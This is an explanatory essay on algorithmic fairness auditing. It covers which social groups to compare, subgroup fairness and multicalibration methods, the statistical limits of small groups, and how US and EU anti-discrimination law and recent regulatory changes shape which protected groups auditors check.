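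Real predictions tend to widen the gap. Suppose that 100 applicants would do a job excellently, and 20 of them come from a disadvantaged group. A predictive system cannot observe future performance, so it relies on signs such as a well-known school or an earlier job at a large firm. If 60 of the other 80 have these signs, but only 10 of the 20 do, the system will identify 70 excellent applicants. The disadvantaged group makes up 20% of the excellent applicants but only 14% of those the system identifies. In Eidelson's terms, members of such groups are even scarcer among the predictable best performers than among the actual ones.

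Eidelson thinks the case for reducing this pattern of inequalities and social meanings would be just as strong if it had arisen innocently. The case also doesn't require that a rejected applicant was wronged. The applicant gets protection because a better outcome for them would also improve the pattern. Eidelson accepts that other people who are just as badly off, or who have suffered just as serious a wrong, may get no protection on these grounds.

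Some philosophers find that exclusion hard to defend. *But some groups are more equal than others* (2011) considers a woman whose employer fires her for belonging to the group of people with three-syllable first names. She loses the same job as someone fired for being Black or Muslim, and it is not obvious why the wrong done to her should be less serious. The article concludes that the definition of discrimination should not be restricted to particular groups.

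The example is a strong objection to the claim that only members of salient groups can be wronged, but a much weaker one to using salience to choose groups for a fairness criterion. A person with three syllables in her first name can complain that her employer acted arbitrarily, but the next employer will probably treat her fairly. Auditors who compare rates across thousands of decisions are looking for a disparity that is likely to add to others the same group faces.

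Anyone who bases the argument on accumulated harm must also explain why a single decision-maker should be responsible for it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, one person's act usually adds so little to a society-wide pattern that its absence would make no visible difference. This objection has less force when one system makes decisions for a large bank or many employers, because changing that system changes many outcomes at once.

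### What the psychology contributes

Philosophers who defend this view use some of the research on groups. Holroyd describes how the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson applies in-group favouritism to judgements about whom to believe. If people find members of their own group more credible, and their groups divide by race, this bias will add to existing disadvantages. The same bias between people who overestimate and people who underestimate the number of dots would have no such effect, because nothing else in society depends on that difference.

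Holroyd also reviews experiments on how people explain one another's behaviour. In a 1974 study, Hindu participants tended to attribute a fellow Hindu's good behaviour to character and bad behaviour to circumstances, and to do the reverse for Muslims. In a 1976 study, white participants watched a video of an ambiguous shove. They more often attributed it to a violent disposition if the man who shoved was black, and to the situation if he was white. This fits Eidelson's claim that stigma affects how people interpret ambiguous behaviour. But supporters of two American football teams explained events in a game in the same self-serving way, so the bias is not limited to groups that organise a society. It is much more damaging in the case of race because employers, teachers and police officers can all apply it to the same people.

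Tajfel's minimal groups do not count as socially salient under Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, although their members treat one another unequally. Holroyd suggests that philosophers could instead define salience relative to a context, so that "overestimators" would be a salient group only in the laboratory. This definition has the advantage of recognising that the same mental process may operate inside and outside the laboratory, but it would be less useful for choosing groups to audit, because almost any group can become salient in some context.

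Other experiments also support the argument, though they were not designed to test it. The most relevant is Bigler's summer school experiment, where a visible inequality between shirt colours affected children's attitudes only if teachers also used the colours. If adults respond similarly, a disparity between groups that people already use will influence their beliefs about those groups, while an equal disparity between groups that nobody uses will go unnoticed, as the argument's third premise states. However, applying a result about children in coloured T-shirts to adults reading about loan refusals is an inference, and nobody in the experiment lost anything as important as a loan.

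The basketball experiments lend some support to Eidelson's hope that changing the pattern can weaken the stereotypes. Participants relied less on race to sort people when race did not predict who was on whose side. If workplaces and neighbourhoods became more mixed, race should also become a less useful guide to people's loyalties there. This is again an inference, from a few minutes in a laboratory to changes that would take years, and participants in most versions of the experiments still sorted by race.

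### Choosing groups for an audit

*A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives auditors a more practical definition of relevant groups than "perceived membership matters in many settings". It defines them as types of people who represent "plausible causes of inequality in the outcome or in the prediction". Membership may affect either one directly, as when a lender marks down applicants for being women, or indirectly, as when sex affects earnings and earnings affect repayment. The auditor only has to judge that some influence is plausible, given what is known about the society, and does not have to model the causes in detail.

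This requirement excludes the worst of the arbitrary groups, such as people whose reference number ends in 7, since nobody has a reason to think that the number affects whether a person repays a loan. It also excludes "refused applicants", whose approval rate is always zero, because refusal is the result of the decision and not a cause of it. Hertweck and colleagues introduced the requirement partly to answer philosophers who had criticized fairness criteria using examples in which group membership had no influence on anything.

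On its own, though, the definition is too broad. Low income and large debts are plausible causes of missed repayments, so people with low incomes and people with large debts both count as relevant groups. Yet few would call it unfair in itself for a bank to refuse applicants who cannot afford the loan. Hertweck and colleagues therefore add two steps, in which affected people and experts choose a few traits that they consider most important politically and decide which people within each group have an equal claim to the benefit. Hertweck and colleagues acknowledge that both are moral choices. They also concede that the causal requirement may not stop someone from drawing groups to get a convenient result, though they expect it to make this harder.

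They illustrate the method with German credit data. The imagined representatives of the applicants agree that women and men have unjustly unequal chances in life, so they compare the sexes. They then decide that only people who would repay have a claim to a loan, and that the aim should be to raise the average benefit of whichever sex does worse. To measure benefit, Hertweck and colleagues assign these values to an applicant's possible outcomes:

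| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the loan | +10 | −5 |
| Does not get the loan | −1 | 0 |

The most profitable decision rule for the bank left women worse off than men. Other rules considerably raised the benefit of the worse-off sex, and the bank still made a profit.

The same numbers can be used to examine a limit that Eidelson places on his own argument. He imagines a bank that relaxes its criteria so that more Black applicants get mortgages. If many of them default and lose their homes, the pattern may get worse, and his argument would then favour the original criteria. Let p be an applicant's chance of repaying. The expected benefit of a loan is 10p − 5(1 − p), and that of a refusal is −p. The loan is better for the applicant if

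10p − 5(1 − p) > −p, which means p > 5/16, or about 31%.

In the same example, the bank earns 10% interest and loses the whole loan in a default, so it makes money only if 0.1p > 1 − p, or p > 91%. Applicants whose chance of repayment is between 31% and 91% would gain from loans that the bank would lose money on. Approving more members of a disadvantaged group whose chance is below 31% would hurt them. These values are invented, and a real default may harm a family far more, which would raise the 31% threshold. But an auditor who finds unequal approval rates needs some estimate of this kind before recommending that the bank equalise them.

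### Why one method may not suit every group

Choosing a salient group is only the first step, because groups differ in social meaning. Wang therefore wants researchers to justify applying a method developed for one attribute to another.

Her clearest example is a well-known benchmark for stereotypes. Its designers took 16 stereotypes from earlier research, such as the belief that women should not work in science and engineering or that Asians drive badly, and inserted every group into every sentence. The benchmark therefore counts "Asians should not be in the STEM fields" as a stereotype, although the usual stereotype about Asians in science is nearly the opposite. Averaging a model's agreement across all the sentences would mix familiar prejudices with statements that have the same form but don't repeat a familiar prejudice.

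Another evaluation that Wang discusses divides age into ten-year steps and compares people over 60 with everyone younger, while American employment law protects workers aged 40 and over. It also covers decisions ranging from loans to dating. Most people think it wrong to refuse someone a loan because of their sex, but find it reasonable to consider sex when dating. A single test for every attribute and decision would count both as discrimination.

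Methods from social psychology have the same limits. The Bogardus Social Distance scale measures prejudice partly by people's willingness to marry a member of another group. A white person's refusal to marry anyone Black may well reveal prejudice, but a heterosexual man's willingness to marry a woman doesn't show whether he is sexist. Wang also points to research showing that positive contact between groups can reduce prejudice. Men and women usually live and work together, while people of different races often do not, so an approach that relies on everyday contact starts from very different conditions for gender than for race.

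Wang thinks the same method can sometimes be used for several groups. A comparison of wages works for race and sex, and using it for disability as well could draw attention to a group that researchers often overlook. She also thinks that attention to context can shorten the list of groups to compare. The groups that belong on the list depend on the place. Caste matters greatly in India, for example, and race may matter less there than in the United States. Yet one review she cites found that 84% of the papers it analysed from the fairness conference FAccT used participants from Western countries, and 63% used participants only from the United States. A researcher who applies the American list in another country may therefore check groups that have little social meaning there and miss the ones that do.

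### People wrongly taken for members

A landlord who refuses to let a flat to a man he thinks is a migrant does wrong even if the man's family has lived in the country for centuries. Fairness criteria that protect members of salient groups seem to leave this man out.

Lippert-Rasmussen's definition can handle this case because it refers to perceived membership. Similarly, the *Stanford Encyclopedia*'s account allows that an employer who fires someone for being a woman commits sex discrimination even if the employee is not a woman. A harder case is a white employee whose employer fires him because he is married to a Black woman. The employer knows he is white, so the employee is not a perceived member of the group. Race still explains why he lost his job. Some victims therefore fall outside the group, but that is no reason to stop checking race.

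Misperception does make disparities harder to measure, because data may record how people describe themselves and not how others see them. The bank in the opening example approved 30 of 100 recent migrants and 170 of 300 other applicants, so the ratio of approval rates was 0.53. Suppose 30 of the other applicants have foreign-sounding names and the bank approved only 9 of them. If the auditor groups applicants by how the bank's staff probably saw them, the rates become 39 out of 130 and 161 out of 270, and the ratio falls to 0.50. Grouping by official status hid some of the disparity because it counted people the bank treated like migrants in the supposedly favoured group.

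Wang recommends choosing the measure of group membership to suit the kind of discrimination under study. Observers' impressions may be the right measure if a clerk meets applicants in person, and self-description may be better if the harm comes from a long history of unequal schooling. Collecting both would show how much they differ, though guessing people's race or sex from names and photographs causes errors and can be offensive.

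### How much salience is enough

Salience comes in degrees. Race affects how people are treated in many settings, while a reference number affects it in none. A regional accent falls in between, since it may matter in job interviews and at school but make no difference to a doctor or a bank. Body weight affects hiring, friendship and medical care. Lippert-Rasmussen requires salience across a "wide range" of contexts but does not say how wide, and no number of settings is a natural cutoff.

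Clear cases can remain clear even when the boundary between them is vague. There is no exact age at which a child becomes an adult, but lawmakers still have good reasons to treat a six-year-old differently from a thirty-year-old. *Relative notions of fairness* treats concern for a group as a matter of degree, saying that handedness would deserve special attention "to the extent that" it determined people's standing in society. But an auditor must either include a group in the comparison or leave it out, and a degree of concern does not determine which to do.

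One way to use degrees is to change the tolerance instead of the list. In the earlier example, five decisions each had a ratio of 0.9, but the combined ratio was 0.59. To keep the combined ratio at 0.8 or above over k equally unequal decisions, each decision needs a ratio of at least 0.8^(1/k):

| Settings in which the group is at a disadvantage | Lowest acceptable ratio in each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 |
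| 2 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.98 |

The tolerance would start at the usual level for a group that faces a disadvantage in one setting and gradually become much stricter for a group that faces it in ten. Counting three settings instead of two for a borderline group would then change the standard only slightly, so any single judgement about salience would matter less.

The calculation requires someone to decide whether renting and buying a home are one setting or two, and whether being refused a job counts the same as meeting a rude shop assistant. Auditors also need large samples to tell a ratio of 0.98 from perfect equality, and such samples are rarely available for small minorities. A strict standard may therefore be hardest to check for the groups that most need it.

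## The case for checking every group that can be computed

An auditor who protects groups with a known social meaning usually checks a short list of attributes, one at a time. Advocates of subgroup fairness object that a system can pass every check and still treat people with a particular combination of attributes very badly, if the auditor never examined that combination.

### How a short list can hide a disparity

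Suppose a bank receives 100 applications from each of four groups and approves these numbers:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 80 | 20 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| White applicants | 20 | 80 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| All applicants | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |

The bank approves men at the same rate as women, and Black applicants at the same rate as white applicants. But it approves Black men and white women four times as often as Black women and white men. Each of these four groups is intersectional, meaning that it is defined by two or more attributes.

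*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives a starker version, in which a system approves everyone in two of the cells and nobody in the others. The problem is named after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party, though it can also arise without anyone intending it. The example is artificial, but *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), by the same researchers, found the same kind of problem in real data. They trained systems on four datasets to be as accurate as possible while treating groups equally only when the groups were defined by a single attribute. The resulting systems were still substantially unfair to subgroups.

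### Subgroup fairness

With two attributes, an auditor can add the four combinations to the list of groups. Kearns and colleagues wanted a criterion that would also work with many attributes. The auditor chooses the protected attributes and a type of rule for combining them. One type lists the attributes a person must have, such as "Black, female and over 60". Another assigns each attribute a weight and selects everyone whose weights add up to more than a threshold. Each rule defines one group, and the criterion must hold for every group that a rule of the chosen type can define.

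The collection cannot include every possible set of people, or "refused applicants" would count as a group. Kearns and colleagues exclude such sets by letting the rules use only protected attributes and by limiting how complex the rules can be. They limit complexity because a complex enough rule can always pick out whoever happened to fare badly in the sample. If a simple rule reveals a gap in a large sample, the gap probably exists in the population too.

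For selection rates, the criterion requires that, for every group g in the collection,

(share of the population in g) × |overall selection rate − selection rate in g| ≤ γ,

where γ is the tolerance. In the example, Black women make up a quarter of applicants and their selection rate is 30 points below the overall 50%, so they score 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075. The other three cells have the same score, while men, women, Black applicants and white applicants all score 0. With a tolerance of 0.05, the bank passes on sex and on race but fails on the combinations.

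Kearns and colleagues weight each gap by group size because nobody can estimate a very small group's rate reliably. But this weighting gives large gaps in small groups low scores. If a group makes up 1% of the population and its selection rate is 50 points below everyone else's, its score is about 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005, the same as for a one-point gap that affects half the population. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) adds that with many protected attributes the measure becomes uninformative, because group size largely determines its value.

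### Searching for the worst-treated group

Ten yes/no attributes can define 3¹⁰ = 59,049 groups, since each group's definition can require a yes, require a no or ignore the attribute. Thirty attributes can define about 206 trillion. An auditor cannot check that many groups one by one and needs a way to search for the worst-treated group.

Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is equivalent to a familiar machine learning problem, predicting the system's decisions from the protected attributes alone. Guessing "approved" for all 400 applicants is right half the time, while guessing "refused" for Black women and "approved" for everyone else is right in 260 cases, or 65%. The second guess is more accurate because the bank treats Black women differently from other applicants.

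Researchers had already shown that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can find a rule that predicts better than guessing for every dataset in a time that stays manageable as the number of attributes grows, even for some simple types of rule. Because of the equivalence, no algorithm can always find an unfair group in a manageable time either. Ordinary learning methods still often succeed on problems that are hard in the worst case, and a method that predicts a particular bank's decisions well will also find unfair groups in that bank's data. But if the search finds nothing, an auditor cannot be sure that no unfair group exists.

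Kearns and colleagues also used the search to train fairer systems. Two programs, the Learner and the Auditor, take turns:

1. The Learner chooses the decision rule with the fewest errors, counting any penalties for unfairness so far.
2. The Auditor searches for the group with the largest weighted gap, averaged over all the rules the Learner has chosen.
3. If that gap exceeds the tolerance, the Auditor adds a penalty for it, and the Learner chooses again.
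4. After many rounds, the final system makes each decision with a rule drawn at random from those the Learner has chosen.

They tested the method on records of 1,994 American communities, predicting which ones were among the roughly 30% with the most violent crime. A system that always predicts low crime is wrong about 30% of the time. The loop produced a range of systems, from one with 12% error and a worst weighted gap of 0.025 in false positive rates to one with 21% error and no gap that the Auditor could find. In the study of four datasets, Kearns and colleagues concluded that large gains in fairness came with a mild loss of accuracy. That fits the middle of this range, but removing every gap the Auditor could find nearly doubled the number of errors.

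### Multicalibration

Hebert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues independently applied a similar idea to risk scores in *Multicalibration* (2018). A hospital's risk score is calibrated if it matches how often patients fall ill, so that about 30% of the patients with a score of 0.3 later do. Multicalibration requires this at every score within every group in a large collection of groups, which may overlap.

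Suppose 1,000 patients have a score of 0.3 and 300 of them fall ill, so the score is calibrated overall. But 200 of these patients are older migrant women, and 100 of those women fall ill, so their score should be 0.5. If the hospital offers follow-up visits only to patients who score above 0.4, all 200 women will miss a visit that their actual risk would justify.

To correct a score like this, a program searches for a group whose actual rate at some score differs from that score by more than the tolerance. It changes the score for those people to match the actual rate, then searches again, because correcting one group's scores can introduce errors in an overlapping group. In this case it would first raise the 200 women's score to 0.5. Of the other 800 patients, 200 fall ill, so it would then lower their score to 0.25. Each correction reduces the average squared error of the scores, which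 cannot fall below zero, so the process eventually stops.

In the worst case, finding a badly scored group is as hard as the Auditor's search. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that measuring how far an existing score falls short of multicalibration can be computationally harder than producing a multicalibrated score. An outside auditor may therefore have a harder job than the company that built the system.

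Multicalibration has a clear advantage over equal selection rates because it never forces anyone to make a perfect score less accurate. A score that gave everyone's true risk would already be calibrated for every group. For the same reason, multicalibration cannot correct unfairness in the records. Hebert-Johnson and colleagues aimed to address discrimination that arises when someone trains a model. If doctors often fail to diagnose an illness in migrants, a multicalibrated score will reproduce that error and predict too little illness among them.

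### When the methods help

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets. The algorithms did not reduce the calibration error of the worst-off group for simple neural networks trained on tables of data, such as credit records. These networks were already well calibrated overall and within groups. The algorithms were more useful for poorly calibrated models and for large models that handle images or text, although ordinary calibration methods, which ignore groups, sometimes did nearly as well.

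Newer methods do better. In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) compare a method of the same name, developed at Meta, with the 2018 algorithm on 11 datasets. They started from logistic regression, a simple model, and measured the strongest evidence of miscalibration across a large, automatically generated set of groups. MCGrad reduced this measure by 56% on average, and the 2018 algorithm reduced it by 1.4%. With fewer than 15 groups per dataset, the reductions were 54% and 36%. MCGrad's benefit ranged from about 3% on a dataset with 11,079 people to 93% on one with 3.2 million.

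Meta has also used MCGrad on its own products. In live tests, MCGrad beat the existing calibration method on 24 of 27 models, and on another platform it improved a standard measure of predictive accuracy for 89% of 120 models. These results are averages over all users, so they do not show how much any disadvantaged group gained.

Choosing better data may improve predictions for a group more than correcting the model afterwards. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) found this for racial groups in intensive care. Adding suitable data helped more than recalibrating the model, and doing both worked best for most groups. Simply adding more patients from a poorly served group did not reliably help.

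### Too many groups and too few people

Ten yes/no attributes divide people into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 full intersections, groups whose members share all ten answers. In a sample of 10,000 people, these groups have fewer than ten members each on average. If a bank approves five of ten applicants, the usual 95% margin of error on the approval rate is about 31 percentage points, compared with about 10 points if it approves 50 of 100. Testing so many groups also produces false alarms. Even if the bank treated all 1,024 groups identically, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would flag about 51 of them.

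Some groups are so small that a statistical test could not detect a disadvantage even if every member were refused. Ferrara calculates how extreme a group's results must be for a test to detect one, given the group's size and the overall refusal rate. In a simplified version, suppose a bank refuses half of all applicants and every member of a group of four. Chance alone would produce that result one time in 16, which is too often to meet the usual 5% standard. If the bank refuses 90% of all applicants, a group whose members are all refused must have at least 29 members to meet the standard.

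Real attributes often have more than two values. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count 2,592 groups in a European example with three yes/no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, before considering age. They note that discrimination in Europe often targets groups within a nationality, such as Hungarian Roma in the housing market, and these groups are already small. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) objects that it is unclear when an auditor should stop dividing groups.

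One response is to count only the part of a gap that chance is unlikely to explain. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) does this with confidence intervals. If a group's selection rate is 30 points lower than everyone else's, with a margin of error of 10 points, the gap counts as 20. With a margin of 31 points, it counts as zero. This reduces the risk that a system trained to remove gaps will lose accuracy by correcting differences that exist only in the sample. But it means that a very small group can suffer serious discrimination and still count as fairly treated.

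### What a measure for small groups should do

Himmelreich and colleagues propose three requirements for any measure of intersectional fairness. The first, minimal justice, is that the standard should not be lower for some groups than for others, and especially not for groups that have historically faced discrimination. Kearns and colleagues' weighting violates this requirement because, with a tolerance of 0.01, a system could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up less than 1% of the population and still pass.

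They also ask that a measure apply one idea of fairness consistently. A measure based on equality should not allow severe discrimination just because it affects few people, as one proposal they review does.

Finally, a measure should not reward bad behaviour, such as knowingly making wrong predictions or avoiding collecting data. Suppose a company's system is right about 85% of people overall but only 15% of a minority. If the minority makes up 1% of the data, its weighted gap is 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.007. If the company collects more data and the minority's share rises to 20%, the weighted gap rises to 0.14 unless the system improves. The company can therefore look fairer by leaving the minority out of its data.

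As an alternative, Himmelreich and colleagues ask whether a system works well enough for every group, instead of equally well. For a group of n people about whom the system is right at a rate m, they calculate the range

m ± 1.64 × √(m(1 − m) ÷ n).

An optimist presumes that a system is fair until the data show otherwise, and uses the top of the range. A pessimist presumes the opposite and uses the bottom. The system's overall score is the lowest value that any group receives. For a group with 80% accuracy, the values are:

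| People in the group | Pessimist's value | Optimist's value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59% | 100% |
| 100 | 73% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 78% | 82% |

The pessimist's approach gives companies a reason to collect more data about small groups, because a larger sample usually raises the value. The optimist's approach could discourage them from doing so, although in tests on benchmark datasets both values tended to rise as the researchers used more data. The formula doesn't work for the smallest groups. If a system is right about both members of a group of two, the range runs from 100% to 100%, as if there were no uncertainty. Himmelreich and colleagues present the two measures as illustrations and say the measures need further work to handle many overlapping groups.

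A standard of "well enough" also permits large inequalities. If the required accuracy is 70%, a system that is correct for 75% of migrants and 99% of everyone else passes. Someone who worries, as Eidelson does, about disadvantages that accumulate over many decisions would not accept that.

### Whether the search needs a theory of which groups matter

Advocates of subgroup fairness raise a serious objection to starting from social meaning. People who list socially salient groups have to know a society well, and they may overlook groups they rarely meet or think about. Ghosh and Wilson found that researchers on bias in AI have studied gender far more than religion or nationality. A search through every group that can be computed needs no theory of how a society works. An auditor can use it to discover that a bank treats older migrant women badly, even if nobody suspected it, and then look for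 the cause.

Someone still has to choose the attributes from which the search builds its groups. Kearns and colleagues selected 18 of the 122 features in the crime data, mostly because they concerned race, and said that others, such as gender, arguably deserved protection too. Hansen and colleagues chose features that they expected practitioners to consider important or "sensitive". MCGrad's users do not have to define groups, but they still name the features to protect.

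Limiting the rules to simple ones does not avoid this choice. "Reference number ends in 7" is a simple rule, and it stays out of the search only if someone leaves reference numbers off the list of attributes. If they were included, the criterion would give a gap for those applicants the same weight as an equal gap for a group of migrants of the same size.

An auditor could try to avoid choosing groups by using every recorded feature to define them. Requiring equal selection rates across all these groups would be absurd, because the bank would have to approve people with large debts as often as people with none. Requiring multicalibration is much more reasonable, because the bank has good reason to want accurate predictions for people with large debts too. Multicalibration therefore comes closer than subgroup fairness to needing no theory of which groups matter. But the available groups still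 depend on what someone decided to record. If the bank never asked applicants about migration and recorded nothing closely related to it, no search of its data could reveal that it refuses migrants more often than others.

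## Legal lists of protected groups, and groups that only algorithms recognise

An auditor who picks groups by their social meaning has to judge which groups matter in a society, and one who searches every computable group still has to choose the attributes that define them. Either could avoid these choices by using the groups listed in anti-discrimination law, as many researchers already do. Critics think the legal lists are too short for decisions made by software, because software can disadvantage people over traits that no legislature has considered.

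### The case for following the law

Choosing which groups to protect is a moral decision, and a bank's statisticians have no special right to make it for everyone else. An auditor who chose the groups privately could pick the ones that made a client look good. Legislators have a better claim, because voters can remove them and people who feel left out can campaign for a change. In the United States, Congress prohibited age discrimination in employment in 1967 and disability discrimination by most private employers in 1990.

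With a published list, decision-makers know in advance what they will have to answer for. Among thousands of possible groups, even a fair system will show a gap for some by chance, so if a regulator could pick the group after seeing the results, no bank could be sure it was obeying the law. With a short list, a bank can collect the right data and test its system before using it.

The law also lets an applicant who was refused because of a listed ground complain to an agency or a court, which can draw on decades of cases about what counts as proof. A fairness criterion by itself gives the applicant no remedy. People who disagree about why race deserves protection can still agree that it is on the list, so an audit can go ahead before they settle that question.

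These are good reasons to have a list, but they don't show that any particular list is right. Sex entered the employment part of the 1964 Civil Rights Act through a late amendment by Howard Smith, a congressman who opposed the Act as a whole. Judges have also treated each ground on the list separately. In 1976 an American court refused to let five Black women combine race and sex in a claim against General Motors. It found no sex discrimination because the company had hired women, all of them white, in the years when it hired no Black women.

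### Closed and open lists

A closed list names every protected ground. The employment part of the Civil Rights Act has one, and so do the European Union's equality directives, which cover sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. The directives forbid a bank to refuse a loan because of ethnicity or sex, but they ban age and religious discrimination only in work and training, so borrowers' protection on those two grounds depends on national law.

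Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights has an open list of protected grounds. It forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of Convention rights on "any ground such as" sex, race and several others, and ends with "other status". Judges can extend such a list without new legislation. In a 2010 case about early release, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the length of a prisoner's sentence could count as a status.

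Wachter (2022) writes in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* that the EU's Court of Justice has long opposed adding grounds to the closed list. Karsten Kaltoft, a Danish childminder, said he had lost his job because of his weight. In his case, the court ruled in 2014 that EU law did not forbid obesity discrimination at work as such, although obesity could count as a disability if it limited a person's working life.

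Open lists may be less open in practice. Foran (2022) points out in *Grounding Unlawful Discrimination* that they usually include no explanation of what a new ground must have in common with the old ones, and that judges without guidance tend to stay with the grounds already named. Article 14, which has an open list, binds states, and they can defend unequal treatment by showing that it has an objective and reasonable justification. Closed lists often bind employers, landlords and businesses, who generally have no such defence if they treat someone worse directly because of a listed ground. Adding a ground to a closed list therefore takes away a lot of freedom at once, which is a reason to leave the decision to legislators.

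Even a closed list reaches beyond the grounds it names. Height is not a protected ground, but as Foran explains, a height requirement can be unlawful because of its connection with sex. Lawyers in Europe call this indirect discrimination, and the same reasoning applies to patterns in data. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, and the employer's software rejects all 200 who scroll slowly through the online form and half of everyone else. Whether the law can help the slow scrollers depends on who they are:

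| | Older people scroll more slowly | Scrolling is unrelated to age |
|---|---|---|
| Slow scrollers among 200 people over 50 | 100 | 40 |
| Slow scrollers among 800 younger people | 100 | 160 |
| Over-50s accepted | 50 (25%) | 80 (40%) |
| Younger people accepted | 350 (44%) | 320 (40%) |
| Ratio of acceptance rates | 0.57 | 1.00 |

In the first case, an older applicant could complain of indirect age discrimination. In the second, the software rejects just as many slow scrollers, but they are an algorithmic group and no listed ground covers them.

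### Disparate impact in the United States

In American law, a neutral-looking practice has a disparate impact when it disadvantages a protected group more than others and the organisation cannot justify it, whether or not anyone intended the result. Many fairness criteria measure such differences between groups. The common test that the ratio of two groups' selection rates be at least 0.8 comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978.

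Several federal agencies have now removed disparate impact from their rules. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations* (2025) removed it from the department's rules for organisations it funds, to carry out President Trump's Executive Order 14281. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) did the same in June. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports a similar change for schools in July, and KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes one for health care. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2001 that private individuals could not sue under such regulations, so enforcement depended on the agencies.

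Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed disparate impact from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. HUD (2026), the federal housing department, proposed in January to remove its own disparate impact rules and leave the question to the courts.

Regulators have less power over employment law, because Congress wrote disparate impact into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) nevertheless told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law, that the commission's reading of those provisions was unconstitutional. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* argues that employers came under pressure to discriminate by race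 because they could be liable for unequal outcomes, whatever they intended.

Former EEOC leaders disagreed, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. They said that the Supreme Court has long treated the bans on intentional discrimination and on disparate impact as compatible, and that the department relied heavily on an opinion by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined. In October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to withdraw the hiring guidelines had gone to the White House for review.

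Withdrawing the guidelines would not end employers' liability, as Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) warns them. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) similarly points out that the credit rule leaves the Fair Housing Act and state laws in place. Late in 2026, the position is roughly this:

| Decision | Federal agencies | What can still support a disparate-impact claim |
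|---|---|---|
| Hiring | The Justice Department considers the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional | The Civil Rights Act as amended in 1991, and some state laws |
| Home loans | The credit regulator has dropped disparate impact, and HUD has proposed removing its rules | The Fair Housing Act, and some state laws |
| Credit cards, personal loans and most car loans | The credit regulator has dropped disparate impact | Some state laws |

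None of these changes removed a group from the list. Race and sex are still protected grounds, but federal agencies now give much less support to auditors who compare selection rates across racial groups or between men and women. "Follow the law" is therefore incomplete advice, because someone can accept the law's groups and still reject its current test for discrimination, or the reverse.

### Using sensitive data to check for bias in the European Union

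Auditors in the European Union often have trouble getting the data they need. To compare ethnic groups, a company has to know people's ethnicity, but EU privacy law generally forbids organisations to process that information. Ethnicity is one of the "special categories" of personal data, which also include health, religion, political opinion, trade union membership and sexual orientation. Sex and age are protected grounds but not special categories, so a company can compare groups by sex or age much more easily than by ethnicity or disability.

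The EU's AI Act originally included an exception that let the builders of "high-risk" systems, such as many systems for hiring or credit scoring, use special categories of data to find and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the Act with a new Article 4a, which extends this exception to organisations that use high-risk systems and to the builders and users of other AI systems. The legislators gave the example of software that scores applications for public permits or licences, which could shut some groups out of a public service. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

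Anyone who uses the exception must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect privacy, for instance by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that comes first.
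- Its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not do.

Article 4a does not require the newly included organisations to check anything. Builders of high-risk systems will have to look for bias, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the deadlines for these systems have moved to 2027 and 2028. The fourth condition could make it hard for an outside auditor to verify a company's results, and a company that deletes its data may have to collect them again to see whether the bias has returned.

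Organisations may use the exception to look for bias that is likely to lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, or to damage people's health, safety or fundamental rights. EU law therefore lets auditors search beyond the closed list of grounds in its equality directives, and leaves them to decide how far.

### What makes a ground worth protecting

Foran looks for features that the protected grounds share. Legislators may have had no common reason for choosing them, but Foran considers that explanation "impoverished". A good account of the shared features would help judges interpret "other status" and help legislators respond to demands to add weight, political affiliation or genetic identity to the list.

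Wachter sorts the usual reasons for protecting a ground into four families, and each has trouble with some cases:

- Immutability and choice: people cannot change their race, and should not have to change their religion. But eye colour is also hard to change, and it is not usually a protected ground.
- Relevance, arbitrariness and merit: race has no bearing on whether someone can do most jobs. Neither does a star sign, while age, which many laws protect, sometimes does.
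- Historical oppression, stigma and structural disadvantage: this reason fits race in the United States very well, but it does not explain why laws against sex discrimination also protect men.
- Social saliency: the ground marks a community, or a group that shapes social life in many settings. This leaves open how many settings are enough.

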